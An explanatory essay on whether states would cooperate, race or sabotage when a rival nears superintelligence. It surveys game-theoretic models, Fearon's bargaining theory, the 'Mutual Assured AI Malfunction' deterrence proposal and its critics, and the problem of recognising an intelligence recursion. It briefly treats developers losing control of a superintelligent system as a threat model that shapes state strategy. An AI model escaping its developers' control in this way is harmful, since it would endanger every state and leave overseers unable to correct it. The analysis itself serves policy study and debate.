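# Cooperation or sabotage when a nation appears close to superintelligence

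## What the question asks and the concepts it needs

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that outdo people at most cognitive work, as Barnett and Scher note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Much of the literature deals with an earlier stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly if AI systems designed their successors without human help, a process called intelligence recursion.

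Suppose that one state seems to be months away from superintelligence. Officials in a rival state have reports of enormous data centres and of a model that its developers will not release. They do not know whether the reports are right, whether the system will obey its developers, or what the developers' government would do with it if it did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, separate three dangers: the other side may win the race, the race may set off a war, and the developers may lose control of the system, which would endanger every state, including the winner. Arms races have always carried the first two dangers. The third is new, and much depends on how seriously leaders take it.

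### Five responses

The rival's leaders have roughly five courses open to them:

1. Formal agreement: a treaty or similar bargain that limits what both sides build, with some form of verification, meaning a way for each to check on the other.
2. Tacit restraint: each side holds back for as long as the other appears to, and nobody signs anything.
3. Racing: the rival pours money, chips and people into its own project and tries to arrive first, or at least not long after.
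4. Covert sabotage: the rival disrupts the leading project, for instance by cyberattack, and hopes to stay hidden.
5. Open attack: the rival uses force against data centres or other targets and accepts that everyone will know.

"Cooperation or sabotage" names only the first and the fourth. It leaves out racing, which needs neither trust nor an enemy's weakness and so may be the easiest course to drift into. It also doesn't distinguish sabotage from attack. A government can choose to say nothing about a mysterious failure in a data centre, but it probably can't stay silent about one that has just burned on television. Tacit restraint is hard to recognise because it looks the same as indifference from outside. A state may hold back because it has struck an unspoken bargain, or because its leaders think superintelligence is science fiction.

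A state can also combine the responses, by using sabotage to push its rival into negotiations or by negotiating while its hackers are at work. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a global halt, describe four futures: a coordinated halt, an American national project that races for dominance, a "light-touch" world in which private companies carry on much as now, and a standoff in which threats of sabotage keep everyone slow. They rate the danger of war as high in the standoff and the national project, and low under a halt, but they also look for ways the standoff could turn into an agreement.

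### Two games

Game theory can help explain why a state might choose one course over another. In a simple example, two states, A and B, each choose between two of the options, restraint and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
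| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, and the only one in this game is for both to race.

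In the textbook solution, the two sides play repeatedly, so each can punish today's cheating tomorrow, and cooperation can be the better choice. The political scientist James Fearon gave a counterexample in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but each would rather live in peace than fight a duel. However long they expect to be neighbours, a strategy of "I cooperate as long as you do" cannot protect them, because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate. A race to superintelligence has the same structure if the winner can permanently prevent the loser from retaliating.

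Now add the fear of losing control. Suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a one in five chance that the developers lose control of the result, and that this would cost each state 10 points. The expected cost is 2 points, and it falls on both states, including one that held back. Subtract 2 from every cell in which somebody races:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
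| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B races, A still does better by racing (−1 against −2). But if B restrains, A now does better by restraining too (3 against 2). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one in which both states restrain and one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

The trust needed to reach the better outcome depends on the risk of losing control. Write *q* for the chance of losing control and *t* for A's confidence that B will restrain. With these payoffs, restraint is A's better choice when *t* is greater than 1/(10*q*). If the risk is one in five, A must think it more likely than not that B will hold back. If it is two in five, A's confidence need only be more than 25 percent. If it is one in ten or less, restraint is never A's better choice, however much A trusts B, and the game is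 a prisoner's dilemma again. Disputes about the danger of AI are therefore also disputes about which game the states are playing. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Rendall and colleagues call the likelihood controversial but think it would be foolish to ignore.

Fear changes the result only if both governments share it. If A believes in the one-in-five risk and B believes there is no risk, B's payoffs are still those in the first table, so B will race. A can predict this, so it will race too, because −1 is better than −2.

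The fear that makes an agreement possible also makes sabotage more valuable to a rival that cannot get one. Suppose A is already racing and B can sabotage it. In the first table, B can raise its payoff from 1 to 4 by stopping A and then racing alone, so it would accept losing up to 3 points to retaliation and escalation. In the second, B can raise its payoff from −1 to 3 by stopping A and then holding back, so it would accept losing up to 4.

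Real states differ from A and B in several ways. One state is usually ahead of the other. The risk may also grow when both race, since each has a reason to skimp on safety. If the second racer added more than ten percentage points to the risk, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. It is also uncertain whether both sides want superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build it. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, though they add that talk of a race could push China into one.

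### Why states fight when a deal would suit both

Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would miss the good outcome of a stag hunt if coordination were their only problem, because they could simply talk. His larger question was why rational leaders so often fail to settle disputes by talking. Each side loses something by fighting, so two states that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose they are disputing something worth 100, the stronger has an 80 percent chance of winning all of it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger side expects 70 from a war and the weaker expects 10, so both would prefer any division that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90.

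One of Fearon's answers is private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japanese intelligence understood Russia's weaknesses in Northeast Asia well. The Russians believed that Japan would not dare to attack and refused to compromise. Japan had no good way to correct them, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

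*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies this argument to AI. Satellites can find a data centre and roughly indicate its capacity. They cannot show which algorithms are running inside or what the resulting system can do, and the difficulty grows as developers keep their best models in house for longer. Spies inside the project would help. The essay suggests that more openness would probably lower the risk of war, but a rival that learned more might also find more to fear. Private information is a particular problem in the assurance game, because a government that means to race has every reason to claim that it cares deeply about safety, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A safety assurance, in the useful sense, is a promise about how AI will be built or used, together with whatever lets the rival believe it.

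Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, and it bites even when nobody is hiding anything. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself today not to exploit its strength tomorrow. It may sincerely offer generous terms now, but once it is stronger it will have both the means and the motive to ask for more, and no court or police force stands over states to hold it to its word. Its declining rival can foresee this. If the expected decline is large compared with the cost of fighting, the rival may do better to attack at once. This is a preventive attack: force used now because waiting would leave the attacker weaker. (A pre-emptive attack answers a blow that the attacker believes to be imminent.)

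In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. German leaders in 1914 watched Russian military power grow and worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans at the expense of their Austrian ally. Russia might have liked to promise moderation there, but everyone could see that nobody could enforce the promise. Fearon claims only that this problem probably made Berlin much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

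Fearon also notes that a rising state can avoid this problem by giving away part of what is making it strong, as the great powers of an earlier Europe sometimes did when they let rivals take compensating territory. The same may be possible with AI, although the prize looks indivisible at first. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes cause many wars, and Powell (2006) went further, arguing that such cases are really commitment problems. The LessWrong essay makes the same argument about superintelligence. A rival would much prefer an assured share of the wealth and its own independence to risking nuclear war, but it cannot count on either.

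### Whether a lead becomes a decisive advantage

The severity of the commitment problem depends on how much power a lead in AI gives. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could no longer resist the leader. If superintelligence brings one, no outside power can punish the leader for breaking its earlier promises, so every treaty signed beforehand depends on the leader's goodwill. The LessWrong essay puts the chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage at more than 50 percent, but it offers this figure as a judgement and does not derive it.

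The argument for the advantage is that if AI systems quickly improve their successors, and those improve theirs, a lead of months could become a gap that no rival can close. The leader might then outgrow the rest of the world economically or invent weapons that nobody can defend against. A nuclear power would worry most about its deterrent. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could find the submarines and mobile launchers that a rival's deterrent depends on, or build a missile defence that stops every missile.

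Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself has more recently argued that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Intelligence alone does not make a submarine fleet detectable. Others expect espionage to wipe out any lead before it can be used. Even brilliant designs have to go through procurement, manufacturing and training before they change a military balance, which gives rivals time to respond. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment, and Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

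A rival's actions depend more on how long its leaders believe a lead will last than on how long it will actually last. Leaders who think a lead will soon disappear have much less reason to race and very little reason to attack, because the 4 in the tables above shrinks and the 0 rises. Leaders who think the lead will be permanent may act on that belief even if it is false, and may act quickly in a crisis.

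### The gap in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI by a little over half a year on most estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between two recent models. It warned that tighter American rules on rented chips, and new defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs), could widen the gap to nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months for models that American companies have built but not released, and cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have 16 times the computing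 power of the Chinese ones. Other sources report a smaller gap. In October the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. The same month El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek survey in Spanish, reported that China was closing in fast and was ahead on several indicators, with one Chinese model, Kimi K3, nearly matching Anthropic's best at a fraction of the cost. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in test scores can represent many months of work, and a lower cost doesn't make a model more capable. On the automation of research, Rendall and colleagues write that coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle. These agents assist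 human researchers, which is still well short of intelligence recursion.

Whether seven months is a lot is a separate question. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The size of the gap also depends partly on how much the rival can learn from the leader. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American project that went silent as it neared superintelligence would cut off much of that help, so its lead would grow while its rival became unable to see how large the lead was.

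## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence by the threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted that no great power would wait to see what a rival's AI project produced. They argued that states would threaten to disable any foreign project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance, and that this threat would deter every state from seeking such dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

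The strategy's other two parts are stopping dangerous AI from spreading and keeping rivals from getting ahead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls MAIM the linchpin. He is a political scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, and one of the proposal's earliest critics.

### The argument and the ladder

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

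1. A rival's success threatens a state's survival. If the rival keeps control of its superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the AI endangers every state.
2. Large AI projects are exposed. They need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and capable foreign governments can get at them.
3. States will therefore disable a rival's project before it succeeds.
4. Since every state expects this, none dares make a bid for dominance.

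The first premise limits what a leading state can do to calm its rival. Even if the rival believes the leader's promise never to use superintelligence against anyone, it could still fear that the leader will lose control of the system, because nobody yet knows how to control one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics, add that even the leader's allies would have reason to share this fear.

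"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that both dangers will peak during an intelligence recursion, so it proposes aiming the threat mainly at recursion and leaving room for other kinds of AI development.

The means of disruption form an escalation ladder with five rungs:

1. Espionage against the rival's project.
2. Covert sabotage that slows or degrades its work.
3. Open cyberattack.
4. Physical attack on data centres or on what supports them.
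5. Wider hostilities, against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would begin with mild measures and escalate only if they failed. This gives the target chances to back down. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, points out that the attacker needs the milder measures too, since it can't know whether they will work until it tries them.

A standoff of this kind could go wrong quickly if left alone, so the proposal includes several measures to stabilise it. Under the proposal, states would make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited disruption for the start of a war. They would tie any sabotage to stated national security interests and keep discussing which projects they would regard as intolerable. They would avoid hardening their own projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation, and would open those projects to checks,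 such as confirming the location of advanced chips or inspecting data centres with the help of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version needs no treaty, but that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

The proposal partly depends on states staying vulnerable on purpose. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which sets out the arguments on both sides, a government that wanted the standoff to last would put its data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider conflict. It would also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing and intervene without missiles. But weaker security makes it harder to stop the spread of dangerous AI, because a laboratory that a foreign intelligence service can enter is also easier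 to steal from.

### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM combines two claims, and the original paper defends both without always separating them. The descriptive claim is that states will threaten and disrupt each other's projects. The normative claim is that they should keep this possible, because a slow advance under mutual threat is the safest path anyone is likely to get. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed by the proposal's authors, moves from the first claim to the second within a few lines. They expect MAIM to become "the default regime", and they tell the United States what it must do to make the regime work.

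In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that the proposal mixes prediction with recommendation. A defender of the proposal conceded in the comments that the original paper could have been clearer. According to this defender, the prediction depends on current conditions, in which powerful states can watch and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of chips, and have reason to do so when the gap grows large. The recommendation is to preserve those conditions as the technology changes, for example by agreeing to keep chips concentrated even if developers no longer need to.

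Either claim could be true without the other. If sabotage is likely but would probably lead to war, a sensible government might try to make sabotage impossible. Conversely, mutual vulnerability might be the safest arrangement available even if no leading state would accept it.

Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to hold if the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone. If China does expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it takes that action, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give the prediction about a 25 percent chance of holding. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and the result rises to 39 percent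 if each goes up by ten percentage points and falls to 15 percent if each goes down by ten. He notes that the steps also depend on one another, because China is less likely to act if it expects the Americans to fight.

His assessment of the recommendation depends on values as much as on forecasts. He compares a nuclear war triggered by sabotage, a long slowdown negotiated between the United States and China, and an American dash to superintelligence that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape control unless developers get many more years may accept a dangerous way of gaining that time, but someone who thinks the technical problem is manageable, and who fears nuclear winter or dislikes the idea of sharing the future with the Chinese Communist Party, will not.

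### Whether a rival's success would threaten survival

Wildeford and Delaney offer three reasons to doubt that superintelligence means domination. Progress has been steady so far, with China only about six months behind when they wrote. China could probably steal the leading model. And a nuclear power could protect its forces well enough to strike back, no matter what the leader built.

In reply to the first point, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They write that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the AI companies are wrong about automated research.

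The commenter defending the proposal under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a model counts as maiming the rival's project, because it closes the gap. This keeps theft within the definition but somewhat weakens the prediction that trailing states will resort to sabotage. A state that can keep up by stealing has a cheap and fairly safe alternative to anything more aggressive than espionage, and no obvious reason to escalate. Delaney notes, however, that China has fewer chips and might be unable to compete even with an identical model, so theft may not remain a workable alternative.

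Mazarr more thoroughly rejects the idea that there would be a sudden grab for dominance to deter. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and many of its benefits to take years to become usable. But he grants that leaders who expected a sudden shift might act on that belief.

This makes the first premise a claim about what leaders fear, and the two sides require different amounts of evidence for it. Hendrycks and Khoja show that a government couldn't safely dismiss the danger, which is enough to justify spying, contingency plans and perhaps some covert disruption. An open attack on a nuclear power requires leaders to be nearly sure that doing nothing would be worse, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either government would become so confident about an unprecedented technology in time.

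### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A state can deter a rival by denial, persuading it that its plan will fail, or by punishment, persuading it that success would bring more harm than benefit. MAIM begins as denial, since the threatened harm is the failure of the AI project itself, and Abecassis notes that denial is often the more stable of the two when it is believable. He tests the proposal against seven conditions from the general literature on deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, rivals must be able to monitor it, and everyone must know where it is. Two more require the threatening state to have the capability and the will to carry out its threat. The last two require the threatened state to stand to lose more than it would gain by crossing the line, and to weigh such losses and gains when it decides what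 to do.

He considers the red line the biggest problem, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a rival's progress is hard to watch. Even a state that could see everything its rival was doing would still face the separate difficulty of carrying out the sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja think projects are highly vulnerable. The hardware costs billions of dollars, and the data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that powerful states could block them for months or years.

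Abecassis answers that all this would slow a project but probably not end it. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version when something goes wrong. Varied hardware spread among several operators is hard to damage all at once. Even Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, players sabotaged each other freely, and AI progress continued more slowly.

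A delay might still be enough, depending on what the trailing state fears. If it fears domination, it mainly needs to close the gap. Sabotage that delayed the Americans by six months would remove most of their seven-month lead. China could then try to pass them, but it would become the obvious target for the next round of sabotage. If the trailing state fears that people will lose control of the AI, it needs the whole field to slow down, not just the leader. A six-month delay would then only postpone the danger unless somebody used the time to make the technology safer or to reach an agreement.

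The leader's vulnerability to sabotage may also be temporary. Delaney describes chips as very centralised at present and therefore fairly easy to attack, but the leader could move its work into hardened sites or train its models across many scattered ones. This would take time and money, which would itself help the rival a little. A commenter defending the proposal under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states threaten any project that tries to build a large underground data centre. That would keep the target within reach, but it would also bring the confrontation forward to a time when the leader has not yet built anything dangerous.

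### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, within days of the proposal. They argued, as Mazarr later summarised it, that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. They also feared that if governments took the doctrine seriously, each would study the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity, which might produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

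Part of the dispute may be about scale. Crippling a national industry would mean hitting hundreds of targets, but interrupting a single recursion on the country's largest concentration of chips might mean reaching only a few sites. As for the hair trigger, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of war, but they blame the race itself. Without some agreed structure, they say, rational states would escalate anyway, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to outright war once it had lost hope of disrupting the leader's programme or stealing from it. MAIM is meant to give states a way to respond to these pressures short of war.

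Wildeford and Delaney assess MAIM's credibility by comparing it with nuclear deterrence. They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks four and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja object to the comparison. They argue that mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state acts against a project because the project threatens it, even if no one has attacked first. MAIM therefore needs no retaliatory force. It also doesn't require attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer who would never learn who the saboteur was. The table shows how much of the comparison still holds given this objection.

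| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | If MAIM is pre-emption |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | Progress is gradual, with no equivalent event | Still a problem |
| Defenders can see missiles coming | Rivals may miss a project or misjudge its power | Still a problem |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI-run attacks may be hard to trace | Largely irrelevant |
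| The victim's forces survive to strike back | Nobody knows | Largely irrelevant |
| The return blow almost certainly lands | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild | Still a problem |
| Weapons stay under their owners' control | AI may not | Part of the motive for sabotage |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet | Still a problem |

The reply therefore settles two items and turns a third into a point in MAIM's favor, but it leaves four unanswered. Although the saboteur needs no second-strike force, its victim may well have one and may use it. Mazarr also argues that the nuclear peace held because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes being possible.

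This reply is also in some tension with the rest of the proposal. The TIME op-ed called for the United States to make clear that destabilising projects would "provoke retaliation". That may be loose wording, but it is the opposite of the later account. Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early, limited attacks to warn the target that it has crossed a line. An anonymous fault in a data centre can frighten its owner, but it works as a warning only if the owner can work out who caused it and what would make the attacks stop.

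(Hendrycks and Khoja call all this pre-emption and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In the strict sense most of it would be preventive.)

The leading country might be able to deter the sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who took this seriously might prefer to live with the risk of American superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can deter, because American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure and nobody has taken down the power grid. If they are right, a similar hint about data centres might deter the attacks that MAIM depends on.

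Their other replies are more convincing for mild measures than for severe ones. Intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign laboratories, and cyber commands routinely prepare disruptions against rivals. Norms can also change, since nuclear deterrence itself would have sounded absurd in 1930. These points make espionage and covert disruption plausible, but those are the measures most likely to produce only a modest delay. A nuclear-armed victim has the most reason to respond with force to attacks that could do lasting damage. Delaney agrees that attacks become much less likely as they become more severe, though he adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

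### Whether the threat would restrain the leader

Rehman and colleagues argue that even a believable threat might fail, because the leader loses its programme whether it halts or a rival wrecks the project. If it continues, it at least has a chance of reaching superintelligence.

The payoffs from the simple race between states A and B make the point precise. Winning alone is worth 4 to A, shared restraint is worth 3, and falling behind is worth 0. Write *p* for the chance that B's sabotage stops A's bid and leaves A behind. The bid is then worth 4(1 − *p*) to A. What A does depends on what it would get by halting:

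- If A halts and B carries on, A gets 0. The bid is worth more than that whenever sabotage has any chance of failing, so the threat deters nothing. This is the RAND objection.
- Suppose that B also punishes a failed bid, at a cost to A of a further 4 points. The bid is now worth 4 − 8*p*, and A does better to halt once sabotage is more likely than not to succeed.
- Suppose instead that B adds no punishment but halts whenever A does. Halting is now worth 3, and A prefers it once *p* is above one in four.

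Abecassis expects a threat of mere delay to be too weak a deterrent when the prize is this large, so he thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, as in the second case. He considers punishment much more dangerous because it means attacking things other than AI projects. The third case offers an alternative that depends less on force. B needs only half the sabotage capability it needed in the second case, provided that A trusts B to hold back. Similarly, Delaney argues that the United States would probably escalate if China disrupted American projects while pushing ahead with its own, but that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself.

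Another objection is that the standoff isn't an equilibrium. The prize may be so vast, even unlimited, that each state gains by racing whenever the other holds back, and sabotage that only delays a project cannot outweigh it. The size of the prize does matter a great deal. If winning alone were worth 400 and shared restraint still only 3, sabotage would have to succeed more than 99 percent of the time to keep A from trying. If the prize were infinite, no finite threat would be enough. But an infinite prize assumes the conclusion, and if a state could lose control of its superintelligence, the possible loss may be just as unlimited, so the calculation gives no answer. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues without infinities that leaders who see defeat as the worst outcome will run even a high risk of catastrophe, and that deterrence becomes a burden they accept in order to compete.

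Governments are often more cautious than a calculation of average payoffs would suggest, though some leaders might reason that way. Abecassis acknowledges that a high chance of losing an enormous investment or starting a war could deter a state even if the average payoff favoured the gamble. Delaney thinks that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, and that Washington could meet most of its goals even if China remained a great power.

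Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection mainly by claiming less for MAIM. They say it can be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats aimed at recursion would push such a state towards less dangerous methods, and it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, everyone would know that its intentions were hostile and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would continue once it foresaw these consequences.

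This thesis is more modest than the claim that no state dares make a bid, and it's easier to defend. But hardening is weak evidence of hostility, because a government that merely feared attack would also harden its data centres. Several of MAIM's critics recommend doing so. Mazarr wants dispersed and protected AI infrastructure as part of an alternative built on restraint and resilience, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a more resilient AI industry. If an American government took this advice, a Chinese government that had read Hendrycks and Khoja would see it as preparing a bid for superintelligence.

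The threat of sabotage could also speed up the race it is meant to slow. Mazarr points out that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone strikes may be able to prevent the strike, so expecting sabotage gives a state reason to hurry and to hide its work. Nuclear arsenals allow more delay, because a state can build a bomb and leave it unused for decades. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that for people who expect a general AI to escape control, building one is equivalent to firing a weapon. The developer knows that a rival with this view has to strike before the AI is finished.

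### From deterrence to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation. States would rather have some view of each other's projects, and some leverage over them, than race without either. A wary government will not sign a promise to halt unless it can detect cheating and stop it. Inspections and chip tracking could reveal cheating, but governments are slow to accept such intrusions without a strong reason. The threat of sabotage gives them that reason, and the ability to carry it out provides a way to enforce the agreement. Over time, states could rely more on treaty inspections and less on unilateral spying.

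The proposal is partly persuasive. States have no court to enforce their agreements, and a credible ability to disable a secret project is one of the few things that could take the place of one. It would also ease the commitment problem, since a leader whose project stayed vulnerable would be less able to break the agreement later. Delaney adds that both sides in a standoff would have reason to develop good verification, because without it each would fear that the other was about to break out in secret.

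But Abecassis finds the argument circular. B is supposed to threaten sabotage to make A accept inspections, but to threaten effectively, B needs those inspections to tell when A is doing something that deserves sabotage. The only way out he sees is for B to threaten targets it can already find, such as harmless AI projects or targets outside AI. States tend to resist such blackmail, and B would not know how far to trust any transparency it obtained this way.

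Espionage can break this circle. If laboratories are as easy to penetrate as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, B can see enough to make a first threat, and inspections can follow. Cooperation is therefore easiest to reach early, while projects are still exposed and neither government feels much urgency about them, because the leader later has more to hide and more reason to hide it.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to this route, in which the United States threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its projects and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. They consider this risky but not obviously riskier than a standoff without clear rules, and it preserves the chance of winning. It might also be easier to defend at home, where opponents could portray a deal made under threat as surrender. Delaney suggests a president could avoid that charge by saying the country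 was slowing down because of its own safety concerns.

A leader that fears sabotage can respond by fortifying its project as easily as by agreeing to a treaty. To make a treaty more attractive, the rival has to promise not to attack a project that stays within the agreed limits, and to keep to the same limits itself. Inspections make that promise harder to trust in one respect, because a leader that opens its data centres shows a possible attacker where to strike.

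## Whether a rival would recognise the moment to act

A state has to notice that a rival's project has become dangerous before it can bargain over the project or sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose treating an intelligence recursion as a red line, a threshold that a state announces in advance and says it will respond to. Whether this would work depends on how a recursion would look from another country.

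### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that no event short of AGI itself would settle whether AGI was close. If he is right, a rival may not recognise the moment to act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People in a group all try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried.

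A fire alarm solves this problem by making the danger common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave the building without looking foolish. This works even though most alarms are false and smoke coming from under a door is a stronger sign of fire.

Yudkowsky argues that AI gives many signs of progress but no clear signal that it is time to act. Some people once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's later victory at Go more seriously because its methods were more general, but anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easy too. After any milestone, people can disagree about how much it shows that AI has advanced and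 how much it shows that the task was easier than expected.

Even the inventors may not see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, two years before his first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that flight was 50 years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Outsiders are even less able to predict a breakthrough, because its date depends on what the best-informed people know. While Fermi's reactor was running in Chicago, a physicist who hadn't heard about it could reasonably have thought that nuclear energy was decades off. A government whose laboratories are months behind might make the same mistake if it judges the leading country's progress by its own engineers' difficulties.

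Yudkowsky was writing about when researchers should start working on AI safety. States differ from the students in the waiting room because an intelligence agency can worry in private and start spying without anyone else's agreement. But before an open attack, leaders would have to persuade generals, ministers and probably allies that the danger was real. The lack of a clear alarm therefore matters most for the most aggressive responses.

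A commenter under the essay points out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to do so. A somewhat arbitrary event might therefore work as an alarm if people had agreed on it and rehearsed their response. A red line at recursion would be an attempt to create such an alarm.

Choosing the event is hard, though. At a conference where prominent researchers had been agreeing that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, results on that test improved greatly and unexpectedly, although they fell short of 80 percent.

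### Progress in small steps

A recursion looks like a better trigger than AGI because it is something a developer does, so nobody has to agree on how intelligent the system is. Abecassis quotes a post in which Hendrycks describes the red line as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The number of AIs no longer shows whether a developer has crossed that line, so a rival would have to judge whether the research is fully automated. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, but humans still had a part in all the research that the company measured.

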